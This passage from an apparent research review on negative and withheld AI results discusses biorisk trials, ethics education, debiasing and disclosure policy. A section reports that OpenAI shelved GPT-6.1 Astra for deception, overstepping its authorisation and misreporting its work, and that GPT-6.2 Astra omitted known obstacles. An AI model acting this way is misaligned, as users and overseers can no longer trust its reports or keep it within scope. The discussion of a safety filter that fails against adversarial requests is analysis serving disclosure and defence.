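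This result is compatible with Active Site's, because answering questions on a screen is different from working in a laboratory. METR notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions about their own specialties, yet Active Site found no clear benefit from o3 and similar models. Novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, and some skills are hard to learn from text. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

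RAND's 2024 trial does not represent its present view, as RAND has since published a very different assessment. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models can already guide a motivated user. They rely on examples, not a randomised trial, so they do not show how much a model adds to what a user could find on the internet.

### How to date and label a null result

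Wording affects how later readers understand a null result. Mouton and colleagues wrote that planning such an attack "currently" lay beyond the models' abilities, and later readers can easily take "currently" to mean their own time. Walsh (2024), reviewing both early trials, quotes a broader conclusion from RAND, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. This conclusion specifies no date or model. Walsh thought it overstated the findings of a study that had tested only planning. He also criticised RAND for not naming the two models, which leaves later readers unable to tell exactly what it tested.

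Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025" in their title, and Active Site calls the result a "snapshot". A short label could carry the other details a policymaker needs. For this trial it might read:

An eight-week trial with 153 novices tested whether AI models improved their success rate. The models dated from June to August 2025 and had their safety filters off. Of the novices who used the models, 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those who did not, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). This result does not rule out a 2.6-fold increase in success with the models. The trial did not test experts, teams or later models.

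The label should also give a date for replacing the result. METR proposes running such trials about every six months. On that schedule, Active Site's result was due for replacement in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work. METR thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest estimating a new model's effect from its benchmark scores in the gaps between trials. This would be quick and cheap, but Active Site's trial gives reason not to rely on it, because high benchmark scores had led many experts to expect a much larger effect than the trial found. The estimates would need checking against new trials, and there are few so far.

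A trial's result can go out of date even if the model never changes, because people get better at using it and other developers build tools around it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards if a later trial finds a danger, which is why METR thinks a few months' delay between trials may be tolerable. The company cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, so a null result from before the release of a downloadable model has to be much stronger.

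## Ethics codes, courses and bias corrections that did not work

Researchers have also tested professional codes of ethics and university ethics courses for people who build AI systems, as well as engineers' methods for removing bias from software. Some had no detectable effect, and others worked only by the measure their inventors had chosen.

### A code of ethics that changed no decisions

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computer scientists, says its code of ethics is meant as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code influenced the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

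Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 cases and, for each, chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Six cases came from programmers' forum questions about matters such as user data and code quality, and three came from an earlier study of business students. The other two resembled recent scandals, including Dieselgate, in which Volkswagen's software kept a car's emissions within the legal limit only when it detected an inspection.

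The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 cases, for students or professionals. The earlier study had also found no effect on business students, although several other business studies had found that codes reduced unethical choices.

The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. It compared 49 professionals who saw the code with 56 who did not. If half of those without the code chose an action, about 76% of those with it would have to choose it for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For the students, the figure would have to be about 83%. The largest gap was on a case about intellectual property, where 71% of professionals with the code chose one action, compared with 50% of those without it. But with 22 such comparisons, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one gap that large even if the code had no effect.

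The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the study measured only what the code added to a general reminder. It also relied on what people said they would do. McNamara and colleagues had first tried interviews but found that people might not be comfortable discussing their own ethical decisions face to face.

In a more hopeful side result, none of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the Dieselgate story would have written the cheating software. By the study's counts, 12 of the other 44 students (27%) would have, as would 42 of the 105 professionals (40%). The difference between the two groups of students was significant (p = 0.013), but students who follow the news may already have cared more about such issues. Those who recognised the story could also tell which answer the researchers thought was right. Never Work in Theory's *ethics in decision making* (2022),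 a summary of the study for programmers, suggested using scandals as lessons but warned that the sample was very small.

### A correction that hid the bias

Other researchers have tried to correct the software directly. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program assigns to a word based on which other words appear near it in a large collection of text. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors, so the vectors reflect stereotypes as well as meanings.

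In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and co-authors found that vectors trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They worked out a direction g, of length 1, that separates male words such as "he" from female words such as "she". They then measured the bias of a word with vector w by how far it points in that direction:

bias(w) = w · g

From words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted this part:

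w′ = w − (w · g) g

The bias of w′ is exactly zero by this measure. In 2018 another group trained vectors that concentrated the information about gender in one number, which users could drop. Both methods greatly reduced the measured bias without making the vectors worse at standard tasks.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias was still there, in the relations between supposedly neutral words. The algebra shows why. After the correction, the similarity of two words w and v is

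w′ · v′ = w · v − (w · g)(v · g).

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" have a similarity of 0.6, and each has a component of 0.3 in the direction of "she". The correction lowers their similarity only to 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still include "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so anyone can still guess the stereotyped gender from them.

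Gonen and Goldberg used a program to sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups by similarity alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 words and used it to predict the original gender association of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | 2016 method: before | 2016 method: after | 2018 method: ordinary vectors | 2018 method: corrected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
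| Sorting words into two groups | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting the gender of new words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the most gendered words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any good set of vectors would place together because of what they mean. The results for professions are better evidence of stereotyping. The correlation between a profession's bias and the number of male-associated words near it fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 after the 2016 correction. Gonen and Goldberg did not test a finished product, but they warned that a program for sorting CVs could learn from such clues to prefer men, even without being given anyone's gender.

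Bolukbasi's group had mentioned this "indirect bias" in a longer version of its paper, but had not measured how much of it remained after correction. Researchers judged both corrections by the same quantity the corrections targeted. Anthropic had a similar problem when it trained Claude on imitations of its own blackmail test.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in language models, which developers train not to express stereotypes. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) describes several earlier studies in which models passed tests of explicit bias but still made stereotyped associations. In one, larger models showed less explicit bias and more implicit bias. The 2026 study therefore gave models seven kinds of task about the same groups of people, to see whether a bias missing from one task appeared in another.

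In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that training models to behave acceptably had increased their racial stereotyping in word-association tasks. When the context was ambiguous, the trained models were less likely than untrained ones to represent race in their early layers, so their safeguards probably did not activate. Sun and colleagues reduced the bias by making the early layers represent race more strongly, whereas the word-vector methods had tried to delete gender. Word-association tasks do not measure decisions, so a developer would also need to test the remedy on tasks such as ranking job applicants.

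### Whether ethics courses work

Universities have been adding ethics to computing degrees, but few have tested the results carefully. *Ethics in AI for Higher Education* (2026), a systematic review, covers just 25 studies in which students were taught AI ethics, published between 2021 and May 2025.

Some of the best evidence that ethics teaching helps comes from the University of Toronto, where Diane Horton and colleagues put two ethics modules into a programming course. Somerset's *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'* reports that the 217 students who took the modules and the 624 who did not began with nearly equal scores for interest in ethics and confidence in handling it (28.1 and 27.9). Afterwards the scores were 32.4 and 28.2, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is substantial for two modules.

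A follow-up study gave a partly negative result, which the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises as "more is not necessarily better". Taking several modules in one semester did not raise students' confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, but another module brought them back up. A department could therefore spread a few modules over the whole degree instead of packing them into one term.

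*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports larger gains from role-play and discussion in small groups. Participants improved by 1.43 standard deviations at noticing ethical issues in a design and by 1.28 at reasoning about its consequences. These figures compare the same people before and after the activity. People may score higher the second time they take a test, and participants who have just discussed ethics at length know what results the researchers hope to see. The Toronto control group improved by only 0.3 points without any teaching, which suggests that retaking the test does little to raise scores, at least on that questionnaire.

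In *An Experimental Ethics Approach to Robot Ethics Education*, Williams, Zhu and Grollman (2020) published a null result about their own course. They expected students to learn more by helping to run a real experiment on whether having to say "Excuse me, Pepper" to a robot makes people more polite. Of 32 undergraduates, 19 helped to run it and 13 only attended the lecture about it. Quiz results gave no evidence that the students who helped had learned more. With so few students, the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, so smaller benefits remain possible. Still, teachers considering such a project, which takes several weeks, now have reason to think that a 45-minute lecture might do nearly as well.

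Two of those researchers later co-wrote a broader criticism, *Cultivating Ethical Engineers in the Age of AI and Robotics* (Rea, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). It argues that having students apply codes and theories to hypothetical cases can even undermine ethical action, because real problems are messier and don't make clear which principle applies. It recommends that teachers draw out the ethical side of everyday technical decisions. The argument fits the ACM result, but the paper did not test it, and its data came from interviews with 18 engineering students.

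Courses may also teach something unintended. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 464 computing students and professionals. Those who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism felt more able to deal with ethical problems, but they also scored higher on "techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can solve any problem. One statement on that scale is "Biases in datasets can always be corrected with the right techniques", which Gonen and Goldberg's findings give reason to doubt. The survey cannot show that the courses caused either difference, since optimistic people may be more likely to take them.

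### Attitudes and conduct

Most of these evaluations asked people about their attitudes or confidence. People answering a questionnaire know that the subject is ethics, and they risk nothing by giving a good answer. At work they have to notice the problem themselves, and acting on it may mean missing a deadline or annoying a manager. Confidence can also rise without any gain in skill. Some evaluators acknowledge these limits. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) warns that its end-of-course survey is not a direct measure of learning or of changes in behaviour.

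In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 machine learning engineers, most of them on a university training course, wrote programs to predict the mathematics scores of 20,000 people from the kind of information found on a job application. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first got unrepresentative training data and the second got representative data. The third got the unrepresentative data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got the same data and reminder, plus a short, plain guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

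The reminder made the predictions more accurate, but it did so mainly by reducing their variance, and did little about the bias. The average squared error of a prediction is

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose a program rates women 10 points too low on average, and its predictions scatter with a standard deviation of 20 points. Its mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes the engineer more careful and the scatter drops to 15 points, the error falls by about a third, to 10² + 15² = 325, but the program still rates women 10 points too low. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the reminder had worked.

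Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but this may be because they were better engineers. Most of the engineers given the guide did not understand it, and they wrote worse programs than engineers who had received only the reminder. Representative data helped much more, partly because the engineers who had it worked harder. These results can help an employer choose between an awareness campaign and better data.

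*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from universities that taught some AI ethics. They ranked pay first and ethics last among six considerations in choosing a job. One respondent would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Some had applied to companies linked to activities that worried them, such as military work or invading people's privacy. When the researchers pointed this out, only 55% said they were less likely to apply.

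Abdalla and colleagues had no comparison group of students without ethics teaching, so they cannot say whether the teaching failed. Perhaps even fewer students would have reconsidered without it. Many respondents worried about finding any job at all, which a better course could not have fixed. The researchers suggest more support for graduates who want to work for non-profits or the government, so that they give up less by acting on a concern.

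Horton and colleagues also studied their students during work placements. Their results suggest that the modules helped students recognise and deal with ethical issues there, but the evidence again relies partly on the students' own reports.

### Teaching from failures

If scandals teach people more than codes do, teachers can find plenty of material in the AI Incident Database, a public online collection of reports about harm or near-harm involving AI systems. A class can search it for cases close to its own subject. The database is a poor basis for estimating how often AI fails, because it can include only the failures that somebody noticed and made public.

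*Five AI Fails (and How We Can Learn from Them)* (2021), by the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, is easier to use in a single lesson. It gives real examples of each kind of failure, followed by a practical recommendation. "In AI We Overtrust" describes an experiment in which a robot led 42 people through a simulated fire. The robot passed obvious exits and got lost, but 37 people kept following it. "AI Pwned" covers attackers who fool a system, with examples including patterned spectacle frames that defeat face recognition. It recommends planning for failure by keeping backups and avoiding any single point of failure. MITRE's companion website, *AI Fails*, has many more cases, and readers can send in their own.

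MITRE's recommendations do not always fit its examples. Its main advice on overtrust is for developers to fill in standard forms recording their assumptions about the data and the model. These forms might help another engineer, but they would do little for the person in its example who follows a lost robot down a corridor. Teachers could use this mismatch by giving students only the failure, asking them to propose a remedy, and then having them criticise MITRE's.

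The evidence that students learn more from failures than from principles is still limited. It rests largely on the 19 students who recognised Dieselgate without having been assigned to learn about it. Famous scandals may also lead students to think that ethical problems are rare and obvious. Studying a less dramatic failure, in which well-meaning people did careful work and fooled themselves, might prepare them better for ordinary jobs.

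The word-vector correction would suit a two-hour class, since both the vectors and Gonen and Goldberg's code are public:

1. Students measure the gender bias of 20 professions with the formula above. They write down what result would convince them that a correction had worked.
2. They apply the correction, confirm that the measured bias is now zero, and draft a sentence announcing the result to customers.
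3. The teacher asks them to sort the 1,000 most gendered words into two groups using only the corrected vectors. They should find that about 92% of the words end up with others of the same gender.
4. They rewrite the announcement. Then they decide whether they would let a company use the vectors to sort CVs, and which test they would want to see first.

To test whether the class works, the teacher could randomly assign some students to spend the same two hours on the ACM code instead. Some weeks later, both groups would get an ordinary programming assignment on a different subject, containing a fault that the supplied test misses. Nobody would mention ethics. The teacher would then compare the share of students in each group who look beyond the supplied test and report the fault. If 10% of the ACM code group and 27% of the other group did so, a trial with about 80 students in each group would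 have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

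## Results that are withheld, and the reasons given

A researcher who finds a hidden fault at work may need permission to publish the finding. The people who decide may refuse because they think the result is dangerous, or that it would hurt the business or embarrass the organisation. These reasons often overlap, and an organisation that fears for its sales or reputation can easily claim to be worried about danger.

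### Suppressing a finding and not writing it up

Most unpublished failures are results that the researchers never wrote up but aren't hiding. Suppression, by contrast, means that someone who controls publication withholds a finding because of how it came out, keeping it from people whose decisions it would change.

When judging a decision to withhold a result, it helps to ask whether the organisation would have published the opposite result, and whether anyone is relying on the claim that the result contradicts. If a team abandons a training trick that outsiders have never heard of and doesn't report it, the worst outcome is that another team wastes time trying it. A company misleads its customers when it advertises a filter but withholds the results of a test that the filter failed.

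*The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, an essay from the AI research group TAIRC, similarly argues that organisations should publish sound negative evidence but not every disappointing run. A team should first repeat any test whose result might come from a fixable mistake. If the question matters and the evidence cannot settle it, the team should publish the result as inconclusive. A report is incomplete if it leaves out a result that would have changed a buyer's decision, even if every number in it is correct.

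### MIRI's private research

In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, began a research programme to find an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI hoped that systems built on new foundations would be easier to understand and align.

In MIRI's *2018 Update*, executive director Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

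Soares worried that a good theory of alignment might also help people build powerful AI sooner. An idea like interval arithmetic, which tracks how large the rounding errors in a calculation could be, would be safe to publish in his view because it makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. But an idea might instead resemble probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, though researchers drew on it heavily when they invented systems that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of these its own ideas would resemble, so it preferred to wait to publish them, possibly for a very long time.

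Besides danger, MIRI gave ordinary reasons for not publishing. Its researchers said they thought more freely when they knew that nobody would share their ideas. Explaining half-formed ideas also took time, and few outsiders seemed to find them useful. Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including less outside feedback and more trouble recruiting staff and raising money, but he thought the policy would speed up the research overall. He wrote that nobody at MIRI expected this line of work to end soon.

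Two years later Soares wrote, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported the outcome in milder terms, as "less concrete progress than we expected".

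This was still more than most organisations reveal about a failure. Outsiders learned that an experienced group, which spent about $7.4 million in total in 2020, had tried for more than three years to find an alternative to gradient descent and was now looking for something else. That is useful to donors and to people deciding whether to work there.

It is much less useful to another researcher. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that an approach of this general kind can work. If it can, a team like MIRI's might still have failed 70% of the time in the years it had. If it can't, the team was certain to fail. After the announcement, her estimate should be

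0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 15%.

So the announcement alone should lower her estimate only from 20% to 15% (all these figures are invented). A technical account showing that the central idea contradicted itself would have lowered it almost to zero, while one showing that the team had lost two years to software problems would hardly have changed it. Without such an account, she also cannot tell whether her own plan would repeat what MIRI tried.

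MIRI's secrecy covered successes as well as failures, so it did not create the false impression that comes from publishing only successes. The exceptions did allow some selection. MIRI published other work in 2020, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents, and warned readers that its public work was not representative of the whole.

Even after the project failed, publishing the details would still have been dangerous if the theory was right and MIRI had only carried it out badly, because teams with more engineers would have gained a working idea. If the theory was wrong, the details would probably not have helped anyone build powerful AI. Soares could not tell which was true, and some of his colleagues still hoped to rescue the project, so MIRI had some reason to stay quiet. Outside critics might have been able to tell, but MIRI had chosen in 2018 to do without most of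 their help. Nobody can say whether the policy slowed the work, since no second team was doing the same research in public.

### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led a Google team that studied AI ethics, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper reviewed existing research and argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy, absorb prejudices from text that nobody has checked, and produce fluent writing that people mistake for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

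In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. She asked who had objected and on what grounds, and said she would arrange a date to leave if she did not get satisfactory answers. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had been submitted for internal review a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Some of Gebru's colleagues replied that internal reviewers normally checked papers for confidential material, not for gaps in the literature, and that Google often didn't enforce the two-week rule. Later that December, Reuters reported that Google had added a special review for papers on "sensitive topics" and, in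 at least three cases, had asked researchers not to portray its technology negatively.

Dean may have been right about the gaps, and Google may still have been suppressing the paper. The test for suppression is whether Google would have given the same order for a favourable paper that was equally late and incomplete. If Gebru's colleagues described the usual practice accurately, it probably would not have. Conference reviewers, whose job includes looking for such gaps, accepted the paper.

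"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" came out in March 2021, and the dispute had brought it far more readers than it would otherwise have had. But the paper was unusually hard to suppress, because one of its main authors did not work for Google and its evidence was already public. An employee with an unwelcome experiment on a private system would have had neither advantage, and nobody outside could have reproduced the result. The case is good evidence that Google was willing to interfere, but little evidence of how many negative results the company has kept private.

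### Economic research at OpenAI

In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy. The magazine relied on several people familiar with the matter, most of them unnamed. Two members of the economic research team had left, and one, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate.

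Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a memo that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research about them, because it was itself putting AI into the world. A spokesperson told WIRED that the team did rigorous work to help the public understand the effects of AI, including where it might cause disruption. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had broadened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist.

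The two accounts are hard to test against each other. The critics described a general reluctance, and a company can produce plenty of good research while being reluctant to release the part that looks bad. Kwon's argument is about how OpenAI should respond to a problem, which is not a reason to withhold evidence that the problem exists.

Researchers may also censor themselves, leaving managers with nothing to block. An economist who expects managers to refuse a paper on job losses will probably study something else, such as how people use ChatGPT at work. No finished study then exists to leak, and every published paper can be accurate. Outsiders could detect this only by comparing the questions the team chose with the questions it considered, and companies rarely publish the questions they considered.

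### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI disclosed a different failure in September 2026. The company had planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the launch because the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Mint's reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The model was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

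The information came from OpenAI and reached the public through journalists. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the Journal an interview and sent other reporters a statement. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain as writing that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for how it described its work to users. On the same day, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives general guidelines for documenting the risks of a training run.

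In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. "Held back" is milder than the Journal's "scrapping" and leaves open whether OpenAI might still use the model in some form. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* noted that the company had not said whether it would keep testing the model internally.

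In this case, OpenAI withheld a product but announced the failure, which is close to the opposite of suppression. People outside the company did not need to know the model's exact faults to protect themselves from it, because they could not use it. The announcement may also have helped OpenAI's reputation. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company a fair bit of credit, although he argued that a private company should not make such decisions. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company had launched models before.

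But the press reports left out details that other developers could use, such as the names of the tests, the scores, and a figure for the standard the model had missed. The one useful hint was Jain's description of a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up on a task when it becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but training a model to persist may also train it to overstep. Other developers would want to know how much persistence OpenAI had gained and how much adherence to scope it had lost.

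The missing scores also make the next model harder to judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the overview of its safety report, quoted by Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That sounds related to one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model may have had a much milder form of the fault, or OpenAI may have weighed it differently. The shelved model's scores could settle this, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra cannot.

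OpenAI has one good reason to keep the test questions private. If it published them, they could end up in the training data of later models, which would then pass without behaving any better. That reason doesn't apply to the scores.

### Does publishing a failure help attackers?

The most serious reason to withhold a result is that it may be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm. A report that a safeguard fails may show attackers how to get past it. But if researchers withhold the report, people will keep relying on the safeguard, and some attackers will find the weakness on their own.

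A rough calculation shows how these two dangers compare. Suppose a few attackers already know how to get past a filter and use this to obtain 5 harmful answers a week. If someone publishes the full method, the number jumps to 200 a week until the companies using the filter repair it, which takes three weeks. Publishing therefore leads to 3 × 200 = 600 harmful answers. Staying silent leads to 5 a week for as long as the fault remains, and takes

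600 / 5 = 120 weeks

to do the same harm. If attackers had found the weakness more widely and were getting 50 answers a week, silence would do as much harm after only 12 weeks.

Warning the maker privately is better than either. If the repair takes six weeks because fewer people are working on it, the fault produces 6 × 5 = 30 harmful answers in the meantime. The researchers can then publish, though companies that have not installed the repair remain at some risk. These numbers are invented, but the ranking of the three options does not depend much on them, as long as somebody can fix the fault. The danger of publishing is usually a reason to delay a result, but seldom a reason to withhold it permanently.

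Researchers can often tell companies that use a filter what they need to know, which is that it fails, how often, and on what kind of request, without telling attackers how to make it fail. Kramár and colleagues did something like this when they reported that attackers who adapted to their new probes still got past them nearly as often as before. A developer who reads this knows to add a second safeguard, while an attacker learns little except that an attack is worth trying.

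The two kinds of information are harder to separate when a weakness is so simple that naming it reveals how to exploit it. Some weaknesses have no known fix, perhaps because they affect every model of a certain type. Waiting for a fix could then mean waiting years while more people come to rely on the safeguard. It would be better in such cases to publish the failure rate early and withhold the method.

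### Two proposed compromises

*The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* would allow an organisation to delay or limit publication in three situations: a live security vulnerability, a conflict with privacy or licensing obligations, or a foreseeable risk that nobody can yet reduce. For privacy and licensing obligations, TAIRC adds that an organisation should distinguish what it legally cannot disclose from what it merely agreed not to disclose for convenience.

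These conditions work well on the commercial cases. A finding that some people will lose their jobs to AI meets none of them, and neither does a review of published research on language models. But the third condition is so loose that MIRI could have cited it for almost anything, because it argued that nobody could foresee where an idea might lead. TAIRC also does not specify who should decide, so a company could apply the conditions to its own bad news.

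Navaie, whose small count found that alignment papers seldom report completely, pays more attention to who decides how much to disclose. The proposal has four levels of disclosure, from full publication to delayed release. The level is chosen by a committee that includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and at least one outside expert. An organisation whose expertise is proprietary can sometimes use its own safety team in place of the outside expert.

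The committee has to write down

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
- how likely this is and how much harm it would do;
- whether removing some details or limiting access would reduce the risk;
- which level of disclosure it has chosen;
- a date or condition for reconsidering.

If any of these is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. Committee members sign a public log entry that records what kind of material they have withheld. Anyone can challenge the decision, and a second committee with at least half new members then reviews it.

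Requiring organisations to name a threat would expose any that cited danger to avoid embarrassment. MIRI would also have struggled to meet this requirement, because it could not say who might misuse its ideas or how. But Navaie asks less of early conceptual work than of claims that a safeguard reduces catastrophic risk, so MIRI would mostly have had to say which of its claims were guesses. That seems about right, because nobody was relying on MIRI's unfinished theory to keep a product safe.

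Navaie is more lenient than TAIRC and accepts commercial confidentiality as a reason for restricting access. Navaie draws a comparison with drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods private but publish trial plans and side effects. By that standard, OpenAI could have published the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra while keeping its training recipe private.

### The levels applied to a broken filter

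Suppose a university team tests a filter that many companies use to block dangerous requests to their chatbots. The maker advertises that the filter stops 99% of such requests, and in the team's tests it stops 198 of 200 ordinary ones. But of another 200 requests that the team designed to get past the filter, 62 succeed (31%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 38%). The team checks its code, repeats the test and gets much the same result.

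Navaie's levels look like a ladder, but a team can use several of them for different parts of the same result.

| Level | What Navaie would release | What the team could do |
|---|---|---|
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, the material later | On the first day, log that it is withholding some test requests, with a date for reconsidering |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to terms | Give the requests to the maker, and to a second team that repeats the test |
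| L1, public with redactions | Everything except details that would help an attacker | Publish the filter's name and version, both failure rates, and advice not to rely on it alone |
| L0, public | Code, data, test procedure and results | After the repair, publish the rest, unless the requests would also work on other filters |

Deciding when to publish the redacted report is difficult. If the team waits for the repair, the maker can delay publication by working slowly. If it publishes on the first day, attackers learn of the weakness before anyone has time to respond. The committee might allow 45 days and then publish the report whether or not a repair is ready. A fixed date matters because the team does not know every company that uses the filter, and a public report is the only way to reach the rest. The requests could stay at L2 for much longer, since a company can switch to another filter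 without seeing them.

The maker might object that even the failure rates would attract attackers, and ask for a second review. The new committee would have to weigh that risk against the interests of customers who still believed the 99% figure. It might reasonably shorten the description of the requests. It would have a much weaker case for removing the 31% figure, which shows customers how badly the filter can fail without showing attackers how to make it fail.

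After repairing the filter, the team should retest it and add the new result to the old report instead of replacing the report. Some companies will still be running the old version, and anyone assessing the maker's next filter will want to know that the last one did well on ordinary requests but badly against people trying to bypass it.

The procedure works fairly well here because the people who found the fault don't sell the filter. If the maker had found it, the lead researcher on the committee would be one of its employees. Navaie would still require a named outside reviewer, because the filter's purpose is to prevent serious harm. But a maker that wanted to hide the result could just not call a committee. There would then be no log entry and nothing for an outsider to challenge, unless an employee spoke up or a law required the company to report the failure.

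## Journals, conferences and laws that bring failures into the open

An outspoken employee or a law can expose a failure that a company wants to hide. Failures that nobody is hiding need other remedies.

### Acceptance before the results exist

Registered reports deal with the fear of rejection by moving the journal's decision to a point before anyone knows the results. The procedure has four steps:

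1. Before collecting data, the researchers send a journal their question, hypotheses, methods and planned analysis.
2. Reviewers ask for changes. Once they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the paper however the study turns out, provided the researchers follow the plan.
3. The researchers file the plan in a public archive, sometimes sealed for a while, and run the study.
4. They send in the finished paper. Reviewers check that it followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the evidence, but they cannot reject it because of its results or reopen the argument about its methods.

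The journal *Cortex* launched Registered Reports in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer the format. Authors may add analyses that weren't in their original plan if they label them as later additions. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for researchers in neuropsychology, changes to the plan itself must be minor and need the editor's approval.

The best-known evidence comes from psychology. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

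If that whole gap came from selection, the loss would be enormous. Suppose ordinary researchers also confirm 44% of their hypotheses, and journals publish every success. For every 96 successes in print, there would be 96 × 0.56 / 0.44 ≈ 122 negative results. Only 4 of them appear, so about 97% would be missing. (Some might be in print disguised as successes, after their authors tried other analyses.)

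The true figure is probably lower, because registered reports differ from ordinary papers in other ways. Some are replications, which people often run because they doubt the original finding. In the preprint of *An excess of positive results*, leaving out direct replications raised the share of positive results in registered reports from 44% to 50%. Researchers may also save their riskier ideas for a format in which a negative result does them no harm, and the format may attract unusually careful people. The ordinary papers may not be typical, since Scheel and colleagues found them by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". They acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the format reduces bias.

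Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap. If ordinary researchers confirmed 80% of their hypotheses, they would get 24 negative results for every 96 successes, and 20 of those 24 would still be missing.

Parapsychology, the study of supposed powers such as telepathy, provides a useful check. Most scientists think these powers do not exist. If they are right, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. The European Journal of Parapsychology published an early kind of registered report alongside ordinary papers from 1976 to 1992. *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 of the journal's papers, found significant results in 28.4% of the tests in ordinary papers (66 of 232) and 8.4% of those in registered ones (11 of 131, with a 95% interval of 4.0% to 16.8%). Only the registered papers came close to the 5% expected by chance. Here too, the authors had chosen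 which format to use.

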